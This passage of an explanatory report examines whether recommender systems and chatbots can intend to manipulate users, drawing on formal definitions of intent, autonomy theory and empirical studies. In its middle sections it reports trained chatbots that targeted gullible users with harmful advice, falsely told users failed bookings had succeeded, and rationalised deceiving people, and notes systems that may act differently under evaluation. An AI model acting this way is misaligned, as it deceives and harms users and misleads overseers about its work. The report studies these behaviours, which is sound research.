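The managers of the known feed fit Baron's account much better. They know from the report what their way of getting clicks does to people, and they carry on. They never wanted to change anyone's taste, but on this view that doesn't clear them of manipulation.

This view differs most from the view that intent is essential in the case of the delegated campaign. On that other view, the company could avoid the charge of manipulation by giving the job to an optimiser and not asking how it worked, whereas on this view not asking is a large part of the charge. The company wanted sales, told a program to find whatever produced them, and gave it no instructions about whether customers would have a reason to buy. The verdict is the same whether the indifference belongs to the program or to the company. It also covers the change in people's taste, since that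 change was how the optimiser got its sales rather than a by-product.

It follows from what Klenk says about the politician that the company would be just as manipulative if the optimiser had happened to settle on accurate videos about how warm its coats are. Many people will find this hard to accept, since the viewers would have received good reasons and nobody would have deceived them. The company could answer the charge by having its staff watch the videos and pick out those that tell people something useful about the clothes, then letting the optimiser choose only among them. The aim of revealing reasons would then explain at least part of what viewers saw.

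## Can a trained system aim at changing its users?

The optimiser in the delegated campaign tries things out, keeps what works and changes course when people stop buying, which is much of what a human planner does. This report has so far treated it as a tool and attributed aims only to people. If this behaviour amounts to intent, the campaign did involve a plan to change people's taste, even though no person made that plan.

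### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues describe four axes that a definition of manipulation by an AI system might use: *incentive*, *intent*, *covertness* and *harm*. The first is whether the system has an incentive to influence people. The system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Its influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them.

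Covertness and harm are both hard to measure. Asking a user whether the feed changed her taste may prompt her to say yes. Judging harm requires a baseline, and her earlier tastes are a poor one because people change anyway, often for the better. A program that chooses maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what pupils believe.

An incentive to change users doesn't show intent, because a system may never act on it. Even when its behaviour matches the incentive, the match may be accidental. A new recommender that still picks videos at random could happen to show a user exactly the videos that change her most. Carroll and colleagues want a notion of intent that picks out systems that *reliably* act on such incentives. They stress that this notion makes no claim about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

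### Drawing the incentive

A *causal influence diagram* shows what affects what, from the point of view of a system that makes choices. It has a decision node for each choice, a utility node for the score the system maximises, and other nodes for facts about the world. Arrows run from causes to effects.

A diagram for two rounds of the video app needs five nodes. Arrows go from "video today" to "click today" and "taste tomorrow", from "taste tomorrow" to "click tomorrow", and from both clicks to "score". The choice of today's video can therefore affect the score through the user's taste, which researchers call an *instrumental control incentive*. The diagram for a myopic system leaves out the arrow from "click tomorrow" to "score". Today's video still changes the user's taste, but that change no longer affects the score.

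Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, proved that a system can intend an outcome, in their sense, only if such a route runs through that outcome. The route isn't enough by itself, because the speed at which the user's taste changes also matters. When parcel videos changed her taste only half as fast, a long-horizon system did best by showing her mending videos, even though the route through her taste for parcels was still there.

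### Three definitions of intent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that, roughly, someone who does *a* intends an outcome if he would not have done *a* had it made no difference to that outcome. Suppose a trumpeter plays at midnight to wake his neighbour. If her alarm was going to wake her anyway, he has no reason to play. But if he is practising for an audition, he has a reason to play whether or not her alarm is set.

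In symbols, an agent who does *a* intends to affect *O* if there is some alternative *a′* for which

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O* as it would be under *a*).

EU stands for expected utility, the average score weighted by probability. The inequality means that once *O* is guaranteed, *a′* is at least as good as *a*, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer *a*.

The full definition also covers actions done for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends the smallest group of outcomes that would satisfy the inequality if we guaranteed all of them together. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but it isn't in that group, so she doesn't intend to get it.

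Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, works from criminal law instead. This is harder than it sounds, because British courts have generally preferred to leave the meaning of intent to the jury's good sense. Ashton's definition of *direct* intent has four conditions:

1. The agent could have done something else.
2. It could observe or infer the result.
3. It foresaw that its action could cause the result.
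4. It aimed at the result, or an alternative was available that it expected to be less likely to cause the result.

An agent can intend a result that is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. By the same reasoning, a recommender system could intend to change someone's taste even if it will probably fail.

The second half of the last condition is very broad. The trumpeter practising for his audition could have stayed in bed, which would have been less likely to wake his neighbour, so under this clause he appears to intend to wake her. Ashton defends the clause as what courts do in practice, since they can't observe a defendant's intentions directly. If someone knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head, nobody needs a confession to conclude that he meant to harm her. But the clause doesn't distinguish well between the planned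 campaign and the known feed, because it counts many foreseen side effects as aims.

Ashton also defines *oblique* intent, which covers side effects that the agent regards as almost certain if its plan succeeds. Someone who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance money obliquely intends to kill the passengers. A recommender that only predicts the next click doesn't forecast anyone's future taste, so it can't intend to change it, even obliquely. The answer is less clear for reinforcement learning systems that never explicitly predict the results of their actions and learn only how much reward usually follows.

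Ward and colleagues keep the inequality but apply it to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. An agent intends the outcomes that are its reason for choosing one *policy* (a rule for what to do in each situation) over another. This fixes a problem in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose the best outcome for a recommender is that a viewer falls asleep with the app running, but the recommender can't make this happen. Under the earlier definition, it intends her to "watch" only when she is asleep, whereas under the newer one, it intends her to watch only when its own choices make her watch.

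These definitions depend on the agent's beliefs and goals, which are hard to determine in a real system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, which tests whether the system changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that finds the best policy whenever its circumstances change and departs from its usual policy only for a strictly better one.

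They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which a program runs through a level to collect a coin. If the coin is always at the far right during training, the program learns to run right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this program, it still runs to the end of the level, so it wasn't aiming at the coin. A program trained with the coin in many different places goes for the coin wherever it is.

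The test is harder to use on language models. Ward and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin. It urged the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had been trying to get the user to seek help.

But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 was translating in order to teach him, because it refused once he had nothing to learn. A more natural explanation is that the added sentence made it clearer what the text was about, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. An experimenter who tries to guarantee one outcome may accidentally change other things too.

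### Testing the two recommenders

In the 30-round example, the long-horizon system chooses parcels only because showing them changes the user's tastes. If those tastes were fixed, mending videos would get more expected clicks (16.5 versus 13.5). The myopic system shows mending videos whether or not tastes can change.

The formal definitions use a slightly different comparison, in which the change is guaranteed. Suppose that, whatever the system shows her, her taste for parcels grows as it would if she saw a parcel video in every round. If she sees mending videos up to each round, her probabilities of clicking in the first six rounds are then as follows.

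| Round | Click on a mending video | Click on a parcel video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The long-horizon system would now get more clicks by showing mending videos for five rounds and parcel videos after that. It would gain 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.30 clicks, raising the total from 23.4 to 23.7. The early parcel videos were worth showing only because they built up her taste for them. The long-horizon system therefore intends to change what she likes, by Ward and colleagues' definition.

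The myopic system intends only to get today's click. Guaranteeing what she will like tomorrow doesn't affect that click, so a mending video is still the better choice, at 0.55 against 0.45.

After a glitch gave the user a taste for parcels, the myopic system kept showing her parcel videos *because of* that taste, which could be enough for manipulation on Pepp and colleagues' account. But it fails the test for intent, since it didn't show them *in order to* change her taste.

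The result depends on what else the system could have done. If the long-horizon system must commit at the start to thirty videos of one kind, it still chooses parcels, and it would still switch to mending if her tastes couldn't change. But guaranteeing her a taste for parcels doesn't improve the mending option, which still brings in 20.85 clicks, fewer than parcels. By the formal definition, the system therefore no longer intends to change her taste. This seems wrong, since the change is still how it gets its extra clicks. The simpler test, which holds her tastes fixed at the start, gives a more sensible answer here.

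Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that what someone intends depends on the alternatives considered. In one of their examples, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results. If the alternative is another job that pays the same, he intends only to impress her. They also say people may disagree about the right model, so an auditor who reports that a feed "intends" something should state the alternatives used in the comparison.

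### Chatbots that singled out susceptible users

The simulations by Williams and colleagues are a useful test of these ideas because nobody told their chatbots to manipulate anyone. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already undergone safety training, and put it into four kinds of conversation: therapy talks, ticket bookings, questions about trying something risky, and political questions. Another model generated roughly 128,000 opening situations.

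In each training cycle, the simulated users rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to write more like the top group and less like the bottom group, then repeated the process with the new version. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles.

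The result in which only 2% of users were susceptible came from the therapy conversations. Susceptible users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. After training, the chatbot could give opposite advice to two people whose stories were nearly identical except for these traits. It also learned to single out susceptible users when their gullibility wasn't stated outright. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it looked no worse than the original model. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), also behaved harmfully after training.

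This selectiveness makes it hard to dismiss the behaviour as random, as do the booking conversations. The booking tool always failed, and users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. After another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

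A human who switched tactics like this would clearly be trying to get the good rating. But the chatbot's new tactic came from many cycles of training, so the switch doesn't show that the finished chatbot would look for another tactic if one failed in the middle of a conversation. The CoinRun program that went for the coin wherever it was placed did adapt in this way, without further training.

It is also doubtful that these chatbots aimed at changing what people want. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and think "tampering" better suits deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes in values. The chatbots' conversations were only one or two exchanges long. The researchers tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but this was unstable and didn't make harmful behaviour much more common.

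The closest case is the user who is unsure whether to try smoking, because she gives better ratings later if she tries it. An experimenter could tell the chatbot that she has already decided to smoke. If it then mentioned the drawbacks, this would be some evidence that it had left them out before to influence her decision.

The researchers also had one of the chatbots write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the chatbot nearly always defended harmful advice as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to deceive her for her own benefit. Taken at face value, this suggests the chatbot was sincere, in which case it may not have been manipulating anyone on Noggle's 1996 account. But written reasoning often fails to reflect what actually produces a model's answer. Training had also pushed the reasoning towards justifying the rewarded behaviour, even when that required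 misreading the user's situation. Whether such a system admitted or denied an intent to manipulate, its statement would therefore be weak evidence.

### Scoring intent

Behaviour is also an uncertain guide to a system's aims because a system that fails to change anyone's taste may have no such aim, or may be bad at achieving it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these explanations by measuring how fully a model uses its capabilities on tasks that require combining them. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not use them fully.

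*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also examines the model's internal activity, using small programs called probes that try to read specific information from it. In a simple grid world, the researchers use probes to look for the model's picture of its surroundings and for plans several steps long. They can then check whether the model's moves make sense given what it seems to represent.

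Other researchers want a score that courts or regulators could use. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes an "intention quotient" for analysing, after an autonomous system has caused harm, whether it acted intentionally. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test, which scores a system from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

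- *purpose*, or keeping to a stable goal
- *foresight*, or anticipating consequences
- *volition*, or starting actions without a prompt
- *temporal commitment*, or persisting over time and through interruptions
- *coherence*, or fitting means to ends consistently.

The average determines the system's level, from 0 for an average below 1.0 to 4 for 3.6 or more. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for judging AI agents, includes the test. The lower scores on the purpose scale are 0 for a system that only reacts, 1 for one that can restate a goal but is easily distracted from it, and 2 for one that keeps the goal within a single context.

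Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that nobody has validated the test and that a system might behave differently under evaluation. A more basic problem here is that the test measures how much a system pursues goals in general. Suppose an evaluator gives the long-horizon recommender 3 for purpose and 3 for commitment, 2 each for foresight and coherence, and 0 for volition. Its average of 2.0 puts it at level 2. Chiappetta and Mahari's own example, an imaginary assistant that drafts contracts, scores about 3.0 and reaches level 3. Yet the recommender chooses videos for their effect on someone's taste, while the assistant need not be trying to change anyone's taste. The score may help a company decide how closely to supervise a system, but it doesn't show what the system is trying to do to its users.

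*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) avoids the question of intent by measuring *propensity* and *efficacy* separately. Propensity refers to the manipulative process, including whether a model behaves manipulatively, and efficacy is how far people's beliefs and actions change as a result. The experiments involved people in the United States, Britain and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. The distinction is useful because a model might often use manipulative techniques that don't work, or change people a great deal without using any.

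### Is this only a manner of speaking?

Many researchers would object that programs don't literally intend anything. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against describing AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". Their behavioural definition implies that even a thermostat intends to warm a room, because it leaves the heating off if something else is guaranteed to keep the room at 20 degrees. They admit that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, but think it suits a system better the more closely that system resembles a rational agent.

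Ashton replies to the objection by pointing to intent outside human minds. New Caledonian crows make hooks from sticks to pull grubs out of trees, and in experiments they have made hooks from wire. The law also holds companies guilty of crimes that require intent, but companies act through people who have intentions of their own, so the crows are the better example. They can pursue the same end with unfamiliar materials, and this flexibility seems to be what a thermostat lacks, since it can only switch the heating on or off.

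One way to investigate whether a system aims at changing its users is to change its circumstances and see how far it adapts. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender used its polarising strategy on new users too, but those users responded to articles by the same rule as the old ones. Suppose an experimenter reversed the rule, so that opposing articles made users *less* partisan. A system that had only learned a routine would keep showing those articles. A system that was aiming at partisan users should try something else once the strategy stopped working, as long as it could still learn about users during a session.

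Researchers could also look for the aim inside the system. If probes found a forecast of what a user will want next month, they could alter that forecast and see whether the recommendations changed. A change would be better evidence than behaviour alone, because it would show that the system uses the forecast to choose what to recommend. But Carroll and colleagues warn that a system may not divide the world into beliefs, preferences and moods as people do. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence anyone, even if it had that effect.

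Suppose a recommender passed all these tests. People could predict that it would work around obstacles, so the argument that planned influence is harder to escape would fully apply to it. Other arguments for the intent view would be harder to extend. Strawson's argument depends on ill will or disregard, and a forecast of someone's taste is neither. The Kantian argument requires an end and a plan in which the user plays a part. The recommender would have something like both, but a program probably cannot owe anyone respect.

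People who think intent is essential would then have to decide whether functional intent is enough. If it is, the long-horizon recommender can manipulate its users without a human manipulator, and the company behind the delegated campaign can't excuse itself by saying that nobody planned the change. If only a being with a mind can manipulate, the company keeps that excuse, however carefully its program plans.

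## Is a person less autonomous when someone meant the change?

Whether a program can really plan matters a great deal to the company that uses it. The person whose taste has changed may worry instead about whether the new taste is her own. Philosophers treat this as a question about autonomy, and they have argued about it mostly through cases much stranger than a video app.

Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, describes Beth, a talented student with hobbies and friends. Her professor wants her to do nothing but study. After failing to persuade her, the professor has neuroscientists secretly change her so that she cares more about her work and less about other things. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on each side and decides to study.

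Now suppose a fever had changed Beth's brain in the same way. She would have the same new love of work and the same reasoning about the trip. If she is less autonomous when the professor caused the change deliberately than when a fever did, then intent matters to what has happened to Beth, as well as to what she may think of the professor.

### Wanting to want it

In the 1970s, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed *structural* theories of autonomy, which start from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. One addict craves a drug and wishes he didn't, while another is content to crave it. Roughly, a preference is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection, so only the second addict's craving is his own in this sense.

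How the preference arose is then irrelevant. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, quote Frankfurt as holding that how autonomous someone's choice is doesn't depend on the origin of the conditions that led to it. Beth is as autonomous after the neuroscientists' work as after the fever, provided she approves of her new priorities. She does approve in a related story, adapted from Alfred Mele, that *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* retells. Similarly, in all four cases, a user has made her love of new clothes her own if she is glad of it in December, but not if she wishes she could stop buying them.

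Critics object that whatever changes a person's desires may also change the standards by which she judges them. In another of Mele's stories, psychologists erase the values of Sally, one of the kindest people alive, and give her those of a murderer. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, reflects on this desire, and finds that it fits her new values perfectly. Her approval does not seem to make the desire her own.

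Frankfurt was willing to accept such results, and some ordinary cases support him. New parents and religious converts sometimes report radical changes in themselves that they neither foresaw nor controlled, and few people would say that a mother's love for her baby isn't her own. Dworkin was less willing, and in his early work he added a requirement of *procedural independence*, meaning that nothing may have subverted the reflection by which a person comes to endorse her desires. His examples included hypnotic suggestion and subliminal influence. This requirement makes the source of a change relevant, but nobody has to have intended the change. A feed that keeps people scrolling too fast to think could violate procedural independence without anybody wanting it to.

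### How she came to want it

According to *historical* theories of autonomy, whether a preference is someone's own depends partly on how she came to have it. In John Christman's 1991 version, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her reflection must also have been unimpaired, and she must not be deceiving herself.

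Suppose a user watches a film of how her taste changed. For the planned campaign, the film shows a team choosing videos to make her want new clothes and paying the cheerful strangers, while for the unnoticed feed, it shows her clicking and a program offering her more of the same. She might well have resisted the first process and not minded the second. The planner would then affect her autonomy, but only because she minds being planned for. Another user might be more disturbed to learn that nobody was in charge. On Christman's theory, then, intent matters more for some people than for others.

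In Mele's theory, whether someone intended the change doesn't by itself affect a person's autonomy. He holds that a person doesn't autonomously possess an attitude if she is compelled to have it. She is compelled when something bypasses her capacities for controlling her mental life and leaves her practically unable to shed the attitude, and she didn't arrange this herself. Either a fever or a neuroscientist can cause this kind of compulsion.

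Possessing a desire autonomously is different from being responsible for acting on it, and Mele sets a much higher bar for escaping responsibility. As De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, explains, Mele's condition excuses a person only if four things are true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even a desire to do this kind of thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
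3. Something recently bypassed her control and suddenly and radically changed them, without her consent or responsibility.
4. Because of the change, either she can't bring herself to do otherwise, or the only values that would let her are new ones.

Sally meets this description, but the app's users almost certainly don't in any of the four cases. Preferring to mend a coat in January doesn't make someone unable to want a new one, and the users' tastes took eleven months to change.

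They are more like Mele's Carl, who has vowed to eat no snacks for six months. Someone flashes subliminal messages at him that produce a resistible urge to snack about once a day. He gives in about 5% of the time, so he eats roughly nine snacks. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for those snacks depends on whether the urges came from the messages or arose in the normal way. Eating them was still Carl's own act, though he may have a serious complaint against whoever flashed the messages.

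### Professor Plum and the random machine

The most relevant arguments about whether a planner matters come from the free will debate. In a case devised by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists can alter Professor Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts thinking about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill a man named White. Plum responds to reasons and approves of his own motives, so he meets many philosophers' conditions for responsibility, but he doesn't seem responsible for the killing.

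Pereboom then changes the cause in steps. In the second case, the manipulators program Plum in advance. In the third, he grows up in a selfish society that instils the same tendencies in him, much like what Ellul called sociological propaganda. In the fourth, there are no manipulators, and the past and the laws of nature together determine everything Plum does. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between any case and the next, and he concludes that if everyone's actions are determined in this way, nobody is responsible for anything. Michael McKenna starts from the fourth case instead. He thinks an open-minded person should be undecided about whether the ordinary Plum is responsible, and so should be undecided about the first case too.

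People who find both conclusions hard to accept can say that the neuroscientists make the difference. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) examines several such theories. Robyn Repko Waller holds that a person deserves less blame for an act if another agent effectively intended her to do it and intervened to bring it about. Marcela Herdova holds that being someone's tool can reduce or remove a person's freedom. Some signs of being a tool are that the user secretly ensures what the person does, has an interest in it, and could have made her do something else.

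Philosophers test these theories by removing the manipulator. In Xiaofei Liu's version of the story, which De Marco discusses, Plum grows up surrounded by random radio signals from a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals happen to give him the character and habits of thought that lead him to kill White. If Plum is excused here too, the neuroscientists' intentions can't be what excused him in the earlier version.

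Liu accepts the other possibility, that this Plum is responsible, since random signals are just another of the many causes that shape everybody. De Marco replies that it depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly overturn Plum's values, as the psychologists overturned Sally's, Plum is intuitively not responsible, and Mele's theory can explain this without appealing to a manipulator. De Marco's view is more convincing than Liu's for sudden changes, but the explanation doesn't extend to a feed that changes someone's values slowly.

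A feed also differs from a random machine because it responds to what its users do. Gideon Yaffe's theory takes account of this. He compares two men who have lived in dark rooms since childhood, one because a captor wants to make him docile and the other through bad luck. If the first man becomes rebellious, his captor will correct him, but nobody will correct the second. The first man therefore has fewer lives open to him. According to De Marco and Cyr, Yaffe allows that responding to a person in this way need not involve an intention. The optimiser in the delegated campaign, which also adapts when people resist, could then restrict viewers as a human captor would.

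Yet tracking can't fully explain what happens to people like Sally. De Marco and Cyr point out that Sally would seem no freer if the psychologists died as soon as they had finished. They also imagine that the psychologists go to the wrong address and change Sally when they meant to change a woman called Hallie. In that case nobody intended Sally to kill anyone, but she seems no more responsible than if they had.

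A campaign can reach the wrong people in the same way. Suppose the clothing company wants to change tastes in Leeds, and a clerical error also sends its videos to Hull. If people are less autonomous when someone meant to change them, the viewers in Leeds are less autonomous than those in Hull, who watched the same videos and acquired the same taste. That conclusion seems very hard to defend.

Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that a manipulator matters for a different reason, which is that the victim isn't exercising intentional agency at all when the causal process involves direct manipulation by another agent. That is quite plausible for Plum, since a neuroscientist presses a button as he starts to think, but it doesn't fit someone who watches videos for eleven months and then orders a coat.

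These cases are extreme, which limits what they can show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the "global" manipulation in the free-will debate, which reprograms most of a person's mind, from everyday tactics such as guilt trips, and notes that few people have explored how the two are connected.

### How people judge someone another person has steered

Philosophers' own reactions to Plum and Sally may not be typical. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), surveyed members of the public. In their first study, 78 American adults read about industrial workers who, during a severe food shortage, raid a neighbouring village and kill innocent people. In one version, the government destroyed farm machinery and food stores on purpose, as part of a secret plan to get the workers to attack. In the other, it destroyed them by mistake while starting an economic programme.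 The workers know nothing about the government's intentions in either version.

Participants rated how much they agreed that the workers should be blamed, with higher numbers meaning more blame. The workers' average was 4.35 when the government had planned the attack and 5.32 when it hadn't. The government's averages were 6.27 and 5.05.

A second study, with 334 people, kept the government's plan the same and changed only which village the workers raided. In both versions, the workers hear on the government news channel that the Shaki village has plenty of food. In one they raid Shaki, as the government intended, and in the other they raid the Nobi village on the opposite side of the country. Blame for the workers averaged 3.89 when they raided Shaki and 4.27 when they raided Nobi. Participants blamed the government almost equally in both versions, so they weren't simply moving blame from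 one party to the other.

This effect is small, and the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Workers who hear about food in one village and attack another have done something the news didn't prompt, and participants may have seen the choice as more the workers' own for that reason.

In the last study, Phillips and Shaw looked for an explanation, using four stories and 300 participants. Blame for the person influenced averaged 4.20 when a third party had intended the act and 5.15 when the third party's influence was accidental. Participants also agreed much more strongly that the third party "made" the person do it when the influence was intentional (5.27 against 3.51). But other participants, who were asked whether the *situation* had caused the act, gave similar answers in both versions. Phillips and Shaw conclude that people see a successful planner as controlling someone from a distance,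 even when they think the person was under no greater pressure.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, broke manipulation down into its parts. Across seven experiments, the first five with 480 participants each, people read stories in which a chain of events ends in a death. In one, a tourist on a skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee, and the businessman jumps up and knocks over a table, which kills a man. The researchers varied what the tourist foresaw, intended and did. They combined ratings of moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation into one score from 1 to 7.

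The businessman's score was not significantly different when the tourist merely foresaw his reaction. The table shows the businessman's average score across all the stories when he meant to kill.

| Influencer's state of mind or method | Score | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends the other person's act | 5.47 | Only foresees the act | 5.83 |
| Also intends the death, by changing the surroundings | 4.87 | Only foresees the death | 5.44 |
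| Intends the death, by bypassing the person's mind | 3.63 | Intends the death, by changing the surroundings | 5.42 |

The third comparison produces by far the largest drop. The influencer intends the death in both cases, but the method changes, for instance to a drug that makes the businessman want to kill someone. These participants cared somewhat about the influencer's intent and much more about how the influence worked.

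The closest parallel to the planned campaign and the unnoticed feed would be a comparison of deliberate and accidental bypassing, which none of these comparisons makes. Two other researchers have made it, with conflicting results. Murray and Lombrozo report that Feltz (2013) found a brain tumour reduced people's judgements of responsibility significantly less than an intentional manipulator did. But according to *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect*, Björnsson found in then-unpublished work that an infection reduced judgements of free will and responsibility just as much as a manipulator did.

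All these experiments concern killings and other immoral acts, and none tests whether a preference is a person's own. They may still bear on autonomy, because John Martin Fischer has argued that when people hesitate to hold a manipulated person responsible, they are really reacting to her lack of autonomy. If he is right, people see someone as less autonomous when a planner is involved, which gives some support to the intent view. That doesn't show people are right, because the workers faced the same hunger and made the same choice in both versions of the first study.

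### Silk shirts and orange squash

Economists and philosophers argued about unchosen tastes long before recommender systems existed. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith criticised the assumption that producing more goods must be valuable because people want them. He compared the consumer to a man "assailed by demons" that give him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash another. Making him more shirts may do him no good if the same process creates his craving for them. Galbraith called this dependence of wants on the process that satisfies them the *dependence effect*.

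Galbraith described two ways in which production creates wants, although his argument is often taken as an attack on advertisers. Producers can actively create wants through advertising and salesmanship, or people can see what others have and want it too. Only the first involves intent. The unnoticed feed works in the second way, and it fits Galbraith's description better than most factories do, because the same program creates a taste for parcel videos and then satisfies it.

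Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that Galbraith's conclusion didn't follow. Hayek thought people learn to want nearly everything except food, shelter and sex by seeing others enjoy it. Nobody would want literature if nobody had ever written any, but that doesn't make literature worthless. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a taste must start inside a person to be her own, and it applies to tastes people get from a feed as well as those they get from an advertiser.

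Hayek also argued that no single producer determines what consumers want, since each is only one influence among many. His argument depends on competition, not on anyone's intentions. It is more reassuring about a clothing company whose advertisements appear beside those of its rivals than about a feed that sets the order of everything a person watches for several hours a day.

The philosopher Robert Arrington defended advertising in 1982 partly on structural grounds. He argued that if a shopper is happy to have a desire and doesn't repudiate it, the desire is autonomous even if an advertisement prompted it. This applies equally to all four apps. But his account of whether advertisers *control* people relied on intent. He proposed that one person controls another's behaviour only if he intends her to act in a certain way, his intention is effective, and he intends to ensure that all the conditions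 necessary for her act are met. Advertisers don't usually intend to ensure all those conditions, because they count on desires that shoppers already have. If nobody meant a feed to change people's tastes, then by this definition it could never control those tastes, however reliably it changed them.

Roger Crisp argued in 1987 that persuasive advertising overrides people's autonomy because it manipulates them without their knowledge and removes the possibility of a real decision. Manipulation suggests an advertiser with a purpose. But a feedback loop could also take away the knowledge and the chance to decide that Crisp thinks consumers lose, even if no one intended it.

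Sarah Buss would probably say that Crisp exaggerates the loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulation typically relies on the target's making her own choice, so it doesn't deprive her of the ability to choose. She adds that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all such influence, since falling in love often involves a good deal of it. One possible reply is that false beliefs make someone less able to achieve the ends she has chosen for herself. This reply applies to the viewers of the planned campaign, who falsely believe that the strangers with parcels are unpaid. It applies to the users of the unnoticed feed only if the feed has misled them about something.

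### A secret plan and an unknown loop

Viewers of the planned campaign and users of the unnoticed feed are equally unaware of what is changing them. The campaign's team knows what it is doing and keeps quiet, so viewers could still find out if an employee talked to a journalist, a court ordered the company to hand over its emails, or one of the cheerful strangers mentioned who paid her. The feed's owner doesn't know that it is changing anyone's taste in clothes, so users would learn nothing by questioning him.

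On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, only the campaign manipulates people, because manipulation requires someone to intend the hiding. For a user trying to protect herself, it matters more whether the influence would still work if she knew about it. Alan Strudler describes one kind of manipulation as changing behaviour through a chain of events that has its effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain". The campaign may well fit this description, because the team hides its involvement to avoid making viewers wary. A feedback loop needn't depend on ignorance. Someone who knows that watching parcel videos gives her a taste for them may acquire the taste anyway, just as people who understand the effect of salted peanuts keep eating them.

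So the campaign is probably easier to resist once someone has exposed it. Before that, the feed has the advantage that nobody is trying to hide its influence. A user can compare her purchases in January and December, and researchers can run an experiment, without a team trying to mislead them.

A preference change is easier to resist if the person learns of it early. In the version of the two-topic example that began with a glitch, the four accidental parcel videos only just tipped the user towards parcels. If she had known and skipped a few of them, the system would soon have gone back to mending. By the end of the thirty rounds, she would have had to resist a strong taste that had come to feel like her own. Nobody can warn her in the fifth round if the loop is unknown.

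Consent raises a different problem, because the owner of the unnoticed feed can't ask users to agree to a change he doesn't know about. The campaign's team could describe its plan to viewers and ask their permission, but chooses not to. The feed's owner could warn users that it may alter their tastes in ways nobody has checked, and people do sometimes agree to unknown risks, as volunteers in early drug trials do. But those volunteers expect doctors to monitor them and report what they find. A user who accepts a general warning hasn't agreed to wanting new clothes every few weeks, and she can't withdraw from a change that nobody is looking for. She may have preferences about how her own preferences should change, but she can't apply them unless she knows a change is under way.

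In the case of the known feed, no one is aware of the loop at first, but the managers learn of it from their researchers' report and keep it secret. They could instead tell users what the feed is doing to them and let them decide whether to keep using it. When the managers say nothing, users are like the campaign's viewers in one important respect: someone knows what is changing them and has decided not to tell them.

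## How much do feeds and deliberate campaigns change people?

The imaginary users in the four cases reverse their tastes within a year. Experiments on real people have mostly found much smaller changes, and very few measured tastes. Most measured *opinions*, such as views on whether the government should pay everyone a basic income. Others measured *moods*, such as anger while reading, or *behaviour*, such as hours spent on an app. Any of these can change while a person's preferences stay the same.

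Researchers often report the size of an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group past about 4% of the others.

### Switching a feed on and off

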